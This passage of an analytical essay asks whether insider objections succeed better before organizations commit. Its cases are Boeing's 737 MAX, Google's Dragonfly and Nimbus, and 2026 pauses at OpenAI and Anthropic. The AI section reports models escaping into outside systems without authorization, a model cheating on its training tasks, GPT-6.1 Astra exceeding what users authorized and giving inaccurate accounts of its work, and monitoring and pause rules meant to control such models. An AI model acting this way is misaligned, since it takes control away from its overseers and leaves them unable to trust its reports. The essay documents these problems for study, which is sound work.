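Boeing acted on neither the early warnings nor the later ones, so the later ones could hardly have fared worse. Managers rejected synthetic airspeed in 2013, years before the MAX first flew, as firmly as they rejected a production halt in 2018. The case shows no sign that resistance grew as the project advanced, but resistance may already have been strong enough at the start to defeat everyone who objected.

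There were also few real objections to compare. Ewbank's and Pierson's accounts each concern a definite request, but the engineers of 2015 and 2016 mostly asked questions, which are easy to settle with a confident answer, even a wrong one. The engineers might have done better to request a specific change, such as using both sensors, from someone who could order it.

The Southwest contract explains some of Boeing's decisions well, but not all of them. Managers cited training as a reason for refusing synthetic airspeed, and employees cited it as a reason to play down MCAS. However, using a second sensor would not obviously have required simulator training, although it might have drawn the FAA's attention to MCAS. Pierson's request threatened deliveries rather than the training promise. The people who answered the questions of June 2016 seem to have been mistaken about the danger or underestimated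 it.

Teal's 2020 testimony to investigators supports the same conclusion. He said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him directly. After two crashes, he had an obvious interest in saying this. But if it is true, the warnings failed partly because they never reached one of the two people who approved the design, and raising them earlier would not necessarily have solved that.

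An objection before December 2011 might have worked, because it would have come before the contract, and Albaugh's remarks that January show that a senior executive then preferred a different aircraft. But his preference was a commercial judgment, and he abandoned it when a large customer threatened to buy from Airbus. As with the hydrogen bomb in 1949, fear of a rival put pressure on the organization before it had made any commitment. An engineer would also have had little to object to, because MCAS did not yet exist.

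### Past spending or future losses

In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, the psychologists Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) suggest that the sunk cost effect may have influenced Boeing. They note that the company had already invested a lot of time and money when safety concerns arose, and write that "perhaps" it felt it had invested too much to change course. They use Boeing only as an illustration and studied no evidence from the company.

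If anything, their own experiments count against the suggestion. The researchers asked people online to imagine situations such as taking a niece and nephew to the cinema, with tickets that were either free or cost $50. In some versions the film was boring, and in others it terrified one of the children. Participants rated how likely they were to stay, from 0 to 100. In the third experiment, with 181 participants, having spent more raised the average rating by about 10 points when nobody was harmed but only about 4 when someone was. This difference did not appear in the second experiment, so the result is not very secure. But it suggests that people who can see they are hurting someone give less weight to what they have spent.

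Hamzagic and colleagues recognize the difficulty and wonder whether there is a "point of no return" after which even harm to others no longer outweighs past investment. A simpler possibility is that Boeing's managers didn't believe the plane was dangerous, so they had no harm to weigh against the money. The participants knew that the child was terrified, whereas Boeing's engineers were telling one another that MCAS would shut down or was not a safety problem.

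The dates also give little support to the sunk cost explanation. If past spending had been the main obstacle, the requests of 2012 and 2013 should have been easier to grant than later ones, because Boeing had presumably spent only a small part of the development budget by then. The reasons in the documents are nearly all about future costs, such as training, manuals and customers without simulators. Even if Boeing had recovered everything it had spent on the MAX by February 2013, it would still have owed Southwest the discount had the FAA required simulator training, so it would have had the same reason to refuse synthetic airspeed.

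This does not rule out an influence from past spending, because people rarely admit in an email that they are continuing a project to avoid looking wasteful. Boeing's January 2019 letter also seems meant to justify an earlier decision, although a company facing investigations and lawsuits has practical reasons not to admit fault. Still, the sunk cost explanation is mostly a guess, whereas the exit cost is well documented.

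However, the exit cost was small compared with the eventual loss from the crashes, which Boeing put at nearly $19 billion in January 2020. With only that risk and the Southwest discount to consider, Boeing would have been justified in paying $400 million for simulator training if the training cut the probability of such a loss by a little over 2 percentage points. The real threshold was higher, because other airlines would have objected too and nobody in 2013 could have known how large the loss would be. On the other hand, this calculation includes only Boeing's financial losses, not the deaths of 346 people.

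## Google's Chinese search engine and its Israeli cloud contract

Boeing had promised the 737 MAX to airlines before most of its employees raised their doubts. Google had not yet announced Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, when it dropped the project after staff protested in 2018. In 2021 Google signed Project Nimbus, a contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing, meaning storage and processing power that customers use over the internet. Employees have campaigned against Nimbus ever since, and Google has kept it. The two projects differed in much more than timing, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that objections work better before a company commits itself.

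### Dragonfly, 2017 to 2019

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. Work on a new one began in spring 2017 and sped up that December, after Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, met a senior Communist Party official. Teams in ten offices built an Android app that would hide banned websites and show no results for some searches. They had demonstrated it to the Chinese government before The Intercept, an American news site, disclosed the project on 1 August 2018. Until then, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it.

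Pichai said that month that the plans were at an early stage. But according to leaked documents that Long (2018) described, Google had planned to launch within nine months. In July, the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told staff to be ready at short notice. The company still needed Beijing's approval, which a trade war between the United States and China was delaying.

About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter in mid-August asking for more openness and a part in ethical reviews, so that they could judge what they were working on. They did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned in protest at the end of the month. On 27 November a group of employees publicly called on Google to drop the project. Hundreds of staff backed the call, according to *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018), a dated list of press reports.

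Google's privacy staff had meanwhile made a narrower complaint, which may have done more damage. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box sent people to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Dragonfly's engineers had collected the searches typed there. They looked at which websites Google would show for the same searches, checked which of them China blocked, and compiled a list of thousands of blocked sites for the new app to hide.

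Google's privacy team should normally have reviewed this work, but nobody had told the team about it. Its members found out from the press in August and confronted the executives in charge. The engineers then lost permission to use the data and had to switch to searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which differed too much from searches in China to make the app accurate. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) attributes the end of the project largely to this dispute.

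That account relies on anonymous sources, and Google did not comment on it. Two of the sources also credited the leaks and the reaction inside and outside the company, so it is hard to say what the privacy complaint would have achieved alone. But the complaint had one advantage over the letters. The privacy team only had to point out that engineers had broken a company rule, and a year of work on the project did not weaken that argument. The team did not need to persuade Pichai that censorship was wrong, or that a country with 750 million internet users was not worth entering.

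The team was weak because it knew so little. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who worked on Dragonfly in 2017, said that Google's leader in China did not think the security, privacy and legal teams "should be able to question his product decisions". Secrecy kept most potential objectors from speaking until the work was far advanced, as it had with the atomic bomb. Without the leak, those people might have learned of Dragonfly only when it launched.

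Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that Google had no plans "right now" to launch the search engine. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

### What Google had not yet committed

By August 2018 several teams had spent well over a year on Dragonfly, and Pichai had made the China plan one of his main priorities. The cost isn't public but was clearly substantial. Google's commitments to outsiders were much smaller. It had no users in China to lose and no publicly announced launch date, and there is no sign of a contract that would have penalized it for stopping. Pichai could let the project lapse, and for months he did not have to say whether he had cancelled it.

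This agrees with the experiments in which past spending alone had little effect. It fits the completion effect less well, because Google had hoped to launch the search engine between January and April 2019, only a few months after it began moving engineers off the project.

A launch would have made withdrawal harder but not impossible. Google had run an earlier Chinese search engine for four years before withdrawing it in March 2010, citing censorship and the hacking of its systems. Sergey Brin, a co-founder who was born in the Soviet Union, defended that decision as a stand against totalitarianism. By 2018 he was much less active in the company.

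### Warnings before the Israeli contract

Most employees could object to Nimbus only after Google had signed it, but lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned about it beforehand. They assessed the deal about four months before Israel announced it and wrote that Israel might use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald.

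The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) gives more detail from the confidential January 2021 report. Google would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with its software and could not restrict which services the Ministry of Defense moved to its cloud. But Google estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from banks and private companies as well as the military.

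None of the published extracts advises Google to turn the contract down. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The report recommended getting further assurances from Israel. Both recommendations meant altering the project, which Google may not have been able to do. One of its lawyers had warned that the winning bidder would have to accept a "non negotiable contract". If Google couldn't change the terms, it could avoid the risks only by not bidding.

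Google did bid, and by 2022 it was offering its full range of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense. So the earliest warnings about Nimbus also failed, even though Google could still have withdrawn without penalty. The prospect of $3.3 billion already discouraged it from withdrawing, just as the fear of losing American Airlines to Airbus had influenced Boeing before it signed anything.

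### A contract written with protests in mind

Google and Amazon won the contract in April 2021, and the Israeli government announced on 24 May that it had signed (Israel Hayom, *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector*, 2021). The deal is worth about $1.2 billion to the two companies together. A lawyer at the Israeli Finance Ministry said that the tender requirements barred the companies from shutting down their services.

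Leaked Finance Ministry documents later showed how the ministry had arranged this. The Wire republished +972 Magazine's investigation of them, done with Local Call and The Guardian. The contract runs for an initial seven years. It bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they did restrict use, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties, though the amounts are not public. A second internal Google report, also obtained by The Intercept, warned that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

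Israeli officials wanted these terms partly because they feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. The nuclear executive of 1981 had hoped to pour his concrete before protesters noticed, whereas Israel planned for protest from the start and wrote its protection into the contract. The terms also restrict the companies more than the discount Boeing promised Southwest restricted Boeing. That discount made one safety measure expensive, but Boeing could still adopt it.

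Google disputes part of this account, saying that its own terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. It has declined to say which of Israel's demands it accepted. Its position is hard to reconcile with the second internal report, which said that any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements would be resolved in Israel's favour.

Microsoft also sold cloud services to the Israeli military, but under different contracts. In September 2025, after journalists revealed that the army was storing a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company cut off the army's access to some products for breaching its terms. The Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to do this. Because Israel and the war were the same in both cases, comparing Nimbus with Microsoft's contracts gives better evidence that contract terms matter than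 comparing Nimbus with Dragonfly. The evidence isn't decisive, because the journalists had caught the army in a specific breach and Microsoft withdrew only some services.

Withdrawing also hurt Microsoft in Israel. Its image there was at a low in August 2026, and its local general manager had left because of the investigation into the army's use of its systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Intelligence sources said that Israel planned to move the recorded phone calls to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision changed who stored the recordings but did not end the surveillance.

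### Five years of protest

When Israel announced the signing, some Google employees were already asking management to review the company's contracts, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*. A letter against Nimbus itself followed on 12 October 2021. More than 90 Google workers and over 300 Amazon workers signed it, calling for an end to all ties with the Israeli military, according to The Times of Israel's *Anonymous Google, Amazon workers decry deal with Israel*. The signers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, so nobody could check the numbers.

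After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel began a war in Gaza that killed tens of thousands of civilians. The war made the objectors' case much stronger. An Israeli army commander said the technology companies' cloud and AI services had given the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

The war also made Google's services more valuable to Israel. Soon after the attack, an employee in the cloud division pressed colleagues to give the Defense Ministry more access to AI tools, and someone warned that the ministry might otherwise go to Amazon. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* reports this from internal documents that The Washington Post obtained. The contract may explain why Google could not cut Israel off, but the fear of losing business to a rival better explains why its staff were so keen to provide more.

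On 16 April 2024, dozens of employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and demanded that the company cancel the contract. Google dismissed 28 people soon afterwards and eventually more than 50. It told NPR that protesters had physically impeded colleagues and refused to leave (Michigan Public, 2024). Two days after the sit-ins, Pichai warned staff not to use the company "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" (Fortune, 2024).

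The protesters' methods may not explain their failure, since polite requests did no better than the sit-in. Zelda Montes, one of the protesters, said that staff had first tried the "appropriate channels" without success. In mid-2024 more than 100 employees, including managers, emailed the company to ask for a review of the contract, and Google reportedly ignored them.

The protests later spread to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google dismissed a DeepMind engineer in September 2025 after the engineer criticized the sales to Israel in emails and flyers. The engineer is suing in a British employment tribunal, and Google says the engineer's account is inaccurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. Sofia Liguori, another DeepMind engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. Breese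 (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. That is a real concession, but it does not change Nimbus. In August 2026 a growing number of Israeli ministries were still moving their systems to Google and Amazon.

### How much of the difference was timing?

Politics may explain the different outcomes as much as timing does. American politicians attacked Dragonfly, and in October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end it. Executives who continued the project would have angered their own government as well as their staff, without knowing whether Beijing would ever approve the app. Nimbus faced no comparable opposition in Washington, where Israel has long had strong support. Google might therefore have dropped Dragonfly even if it had signed a contract with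 China in 2017. Nor is it clear that 90 anonymous signatures would have stopped Nimbus in October 2021 if it had still been only a proposal.

Revenue is a less helpful explanation. China offered a far bigger market than Israel, but Google had no guarantee of getting into it or of beating Baidu once there. Google expected $3.3 billion from its Israeli data centre, or $660 million a year, which is about a quarter of 1% of the 2021 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Google could easily have survived without that money. Breaking the contract would have hurt it more, by bringing penalties and perhaps making other governments wary of relying on Google.

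The labour market also changed, but too late to explain why the first Nimbus letter failed. Technology companies were competing for engineers in 2018, so a threat to resign carried weight, but engineers were still in great demand in 2021, when few Google employees signed the letter. Alphabet did not announce its 12,000 job cuts until January 2023. A weaker job market may have made it easier for Google to fire protesters in 2024.

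Management had probably become less tolerant of dissent as well. Some of Dragonfly's opponents signed a public letter by name, whereas the employees who signed the 2021 Nimbus letter stayed anonymous. Earlier in 2018, Google had given in to staff objections to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, by deciding not to renew it when it expired. The objectors to Nimbus can't count on a similar opportunity, because Israel will decide whether to extend the contract when its first seven years end in 2028.

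DeepMind's London staff are also trying to gain influence over projects through union recognition. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked a British government committee to order a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. As of early December, a vote covering about 1,200 employees was expected soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organizers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. Google would still be bound by its Nimbus contract, but if employees knew about the next contract before it was signed, such a right could make managers consider whether they would have the staff to carry it out.

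## Objections and halts at AI laboratories, 2024 to 2026

The Google protesters wanted their company to give up a customer, while some employees of AI laboratories want their employers to slow or even stop their main work. In 2026 two leading laboratories, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), halted parts of that work several times for safety reasons, often after heavy spending. In most cases, managers seem to have acted because of an incident or a bad test result. If employees had won these halts, they would be strong evidence that late objections can succeed.

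### How a laboratory builds and releases a model

A laboratory makes one of its largest commitments to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, long before training begins, when it signs contracts for the huge number of specialized chips it needs. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The laboratory tests the model during and after this training. Employees start using it for their own work, including work on the next model, and finally the company releases it to customers. The stages after pretraining can take months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

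Managers therefore have at least four decision points: the start of pretraining, the start of a large RL run, the first internal use, and the release. OpenAI added a formal check at the third for its Astra model, which had to pass an evaluation of its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) before employees could use it.

A half-trained model is much easier to set aside than a half-built reactor. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can resume from one of them. Managers who stop one training run can also use its chips for another. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to cheat on its reinforcement learning tasks. Engineers discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an earlier checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security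 efforts* (2026).

### Launch dates, kept and missed

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before the safety team tested the model for catastrophic risks, and that the team had squeezed those tests into one week despite employees' complaints. One anonymous source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

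By that point OpenAI had trained the model and set a launch date. The employees who complained apparently wanted more time, not a cancellation, and did not get the extra time. The timing claim predicts this outcome, but the sources were anonymous and OpenAI denied that the testing was inadequate.

In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to publish an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for "additional safety tests". This was the second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI could not take the model back once people had copies, so it had an unusually good reason to wait. Altman did not say whether any employees had asked for the delay.

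Staff objections may have contributed to OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to indefinitely postpone a feature that would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had publicly promised the feature the previous October. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes the decision partly to staff pushback over safety and mental health. This is thin evidence, because it comes from a single article on a small news site that has since closed. The article also names worried investors and a change of business strategy as causes, so the staff wanted something that other powerful people wanted too. In addition, OpenAI's age checks made too many mistakes, and advisers had warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI also did not have to give up a model to drop this one feature.

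### A letter to the government

The largest collective action by AI laboratory staff was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed it, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the United States government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

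Fortune (2026) described the language as careful and slightly vague. The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

The letter was not really an insider objection, because the signers didn't ask their own employers to do anything. Chief executives and chief scientists also signed it, so it doesn't show junior staff overcoming resistance from management.

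The signers appealed to the government because they thought no company or country could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same view among industry leaders. Fermi and Rabi faced a similar problem in 1949, when they wanted the American decision to renounce the hydrogen bomb to depend on what other countries did. In both cases the objectors accepted that the fear of a rival was reasonable and tried to address it.

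The letter affected what the companies said. Anthropic cited it a month later and said the industry needed a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. But on 2 December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

### OpenAI's August pause

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into outside computer systems, or onto the internet, without authorization. After one such incident in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed these jobs one by one as it secured them. It also halted RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

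On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet a new security standard, because the model might be extremely good at hacking. It announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI had already spent heavily on Astra. The model came from the company's largest training run up to then, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When OpenAI paused the work, it said it would eventually release the model (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)), and it did so on 3 September. The pause delayed Astra and led OpenAI to release it with closer monitoring and limits on who could use its hacking abilities.

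The largest run restarted on 28 August, but it is unclear how far along it was when OpenAI stopped it. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as "previously paused". If the run had not begun, OpenAI postponed a commitment rather than interrupting one, although it had presumably reserved the chips.

OpenAI's stated reasons for slowing down were the July incident, the early evidence about Astra, and the rapid progress of its own research. It did not mention pressure from employees. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Their departures might reflect internal disagreement, but they do not show that anyone asked for the pause or that a request caused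 it.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again a few weeks later. On 20 September, after another incident, it suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The first step was to end the affected training run, which staff could do without persuading a chief executive. In August OpenAI had said that its safety, security and research teams should pause an activity when monitoring raised an alert of the most serious kind, unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Such a rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. The rule may not have worked as quickly as intended, since the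 monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The pause therefore produced evidence about the danger in addition to delaying training. But 11 days may not have been enough to find every flaw. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several other vulnerabilities in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the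 fixes.

While the September pause was in force, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been aiming to release in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor as head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal.

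This halt came later in its project than the others in the group, when the model was apparently only weeks from release. It is also the hardest to classify. Jain's team found the problems, and if she recommended against the release, she made a successful insider objection. But the press reports describe test results and a company decision, not a dispute between the safety team and reluctant executives. Jain's official role also included responsibility for safety, so she was much more like the trusted auditor in the experiment on warnings than like a protester.

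OpenAI's outside commitments were fairly small. Customers had been able to use the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, since early September, and the company had not publicly announced its October target date. Google had been in a similar position with Dragonfly. OpenAI cancelled the new model even though its annual developer conference, which would have been an obvious occasion to promote it, was the next day.

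### Anthropic's halts

The clearest example of employees starting a slowdown came at Anthropic in early April 2026, before the summer's disclosures. Its security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and began a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

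That month Anthropic also began a freeze on changes to its RL tasks, which lasted about a month. It had been creating tasks faster than its reviewers could check them, and during the freeze it found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Some of the faulty tasks had already been used in training, so the halt came late for the models they affected, though it was early for the next ones.

Neither measure required Anthropic to abandon a model, and the security team had the authority to set priorities, which most objectors lack. The account comes from Anthropic itself, but it includes an embarrassing admission that makes it more credible. The programme had largely missed the testing of models by outside organizations, during which the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened.

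After those incidents, Anthropic stopped outside tests of the hacking abilities of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also halted the riskier parts of RL training on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some parts still needed a manual review or better monitoring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, judged the training halt more important, and probably much more expensive, than the testing halt. The training halt did not prevent Anthropic from releasing another model, Fable 5.1, at about the same time, probably because that model had already finished training.

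Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason for these August measures. It mentioned the staff letter separately, when discussing coordination across the industry. So the documents support reading the measures as a management decision made after the incidents, even if many employees were pleased with it.

A halt can come even later, after release, when a government requires it. Before the employees published their letter, Anthropic had suspended two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. The models already had customers, who presumably lost access, but Anthropic was not free to weigh the lost business against the danger and keep offering them.

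Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but like Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, it does not by itself require the organization to change its plans. There is no good evidence that Coxon's resignation caused any of the halts described here.

### Staff who wanted more, October to December 2026

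Disagreement inside the companies continued after the pauses. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the companies should keep future models for internal use, and others thought they should stop training new ones entirely. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits first.

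Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the release of one model and would delay pretraining another by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He also called for the government to have the power to halt dangerous training. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* noted that Anthropic had gone public only two weeks earlier, in the largest stock market debut in history. Taking on new shareholders is a kind of commitment, since executives will not want to disappoint them, but the company still announced the delay. Its shares rose more than 10% that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

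Of all the 2026 halts, this delay fits the timing claim best. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, when it had spent relatively little on that model and some employees wanted to stop training altogether. The order of events is suggestive but not conclusive. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills about a pretraining delay, so her article did not cause it. Internal arguments might have caused it, but Amodei and the spokesperson both gave security or safeguards as the reason. The employees who wanted no more training also got much less than they asked for.

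### How much credit employees deserve

Employees may have had more influence than the documents show. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections work partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing and because executives worry about keeping and recruiting staff. If he is right, managers might slow down before anyone makes a formal demand, leaving none in the record. Some of the people who raise problems, such as Anthropic's security team and OpenAI's safety team, also have considerable power to act on them.

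But the companies have much more reason to publicize pauses than to publicize the requests they refused. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary halts while arguing for stricter rules. The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often objections succeed, early or late, but they are better evidence of what makes managers stop. The immediate causes of the halts in July, August and September were incidents and test results, most of which could not have existed before the models had been trained extensively.

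### Why the laboratories could afford to stop

Most of the halts were short, and the companies kept the models and could go on using what they had built. Both facts may help explain why the companies halted work they had spent so much on.

| Halt | Work affected | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Training resumed and OpenAI released Astra |
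| Anthropic, August | Riskier RL training | Several weeks | Most training resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Indefinite | OpenAI went on refining the underlying model |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic still planned to train the model |

If an hour on one chip costs $2, a two-week pause that left 100,000 chips idle would waste roughly $67 million, or $4.8 million a day. OpenAI's actual loss from idle chips was probably smaller, because it continued with smaller training runs and tests. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which would pay for about one to three days of running 100,000 chips at the same $2 rate.

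OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden continues after a pause ends, because the new monitoring uses extra computing, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the model use being checked. In the long run, meeting the conditions for resuming work may be a greater burden than the pause.

Losing ground to competitors could hurt a company even more. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some RL training in August, which probably limited how much either lost to the other. The overlap may have been luck, since there is no sign that they had agreed to it.

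The length of a halt matters, but it cannot explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no end date. OpenAI could still build later versions on the underlying model (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*), so it gave up some months of sales but little of what it had paid to build. The shorter halts caused little loss for the same reason. An 11-day pause delays a company by only about 11 days because it still has the model at the end. If OpenAI had been required to delete its models after the September incident, it would have had to pay to train them again.

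These halts had a low exit cost and preserved the value of most past work. They show that a laboratory can pause despite heavy spending. They are much weaker evidence about whether employees could persuade one to abandon a frontier model for good, because neither company did that.

A halt also provides less safety when the company keeps the model. Cancelling a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but the incidents of 2026 involved models that the companies or their partners were still training or testing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An employee who fears losing control of a model would therefore need to object to its training or internal use, not only to its release.

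## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below covers the main requests from the last five sections, as well as Project Maven, Google's contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. A rival explanation is a reason for the outcome other than how much the organization had already committed.

| Case and date of objection | Commitments then in force | Request | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
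|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, June–July 1945 | About $2 billion spent, plants running, bomb almost ready | Demonstrate the bomb or warn Japan first | Truman went ahead | The war with Japan |
| Kyoto, July 1945 | The same, plus attack plans | Take one city off the target list | Truman agreed | Stimson ran the War Department |
| Hydrogen bomb, October 1949 | Small research programme, no plants or delivery date | No all-out effort to build it | Truman went ahead | Fear of a Soviet bomb |
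| Biological weapons, 1966–67 | Over 20 years of spending, a factory, stockpiles | Promise not to use them first | Johnson made no promise | Opposition from the Joint Chiefs |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The same | End the offensive programme | Nixon ended it | Doubts about their military value |
| 737 MAX, early 2013 | Public launch, orders, Southwest discount | Add synthetic airspeed | Managers refused | Expense of the equipment |
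| 737 MAX, June 2018 | Aircraft in service, delivery schedule | Pause the factory | Boeing kept raising output | No crash had yet shown a danger |
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Contract in force | Cancel the contract | Google let it expire | Engineers refused related work |
| Dragonfly, August–November 2018 | Over a year of work, no announced launch date | More openness, later cancellation | Google ended it | Opposition in Washington |
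| Nimbus, January 2021 | No contract yet | Withhold AI tools from the army, get assurances | Google bid and signed | $3.3 billion of expected revenue |
| Nimbus, from October 2021 | Seven-year contract with penalties | End ties with the Israeli military | Google kept the contract | American support for Israel |
| GPT-4o, spring 2024 | Trained model, launch date | More time for safety tests | OpenAI kept the date | OpenAI thought the tests adequate |
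| Anthropic security, April 2026 | Product and research plans | Put security work first | Anthropic paused most new features | The security team's authority |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Trained model, unannounced October target | Unclear, probably no release | OpenAI cancelled the release | Bad test results |
| Anthropic pretraining, autumn 2026 | Pretraining not begun | Stop or pause training of new models | Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks | Executives may have wanted the delay anyway |

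The last two rows are the least certain. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra to safety concerns "voiced by its researchers", which makes the case look more like a successful objection. But the evidence is one line in a local television station's list of incidents, with no details of what the researchers asked for.

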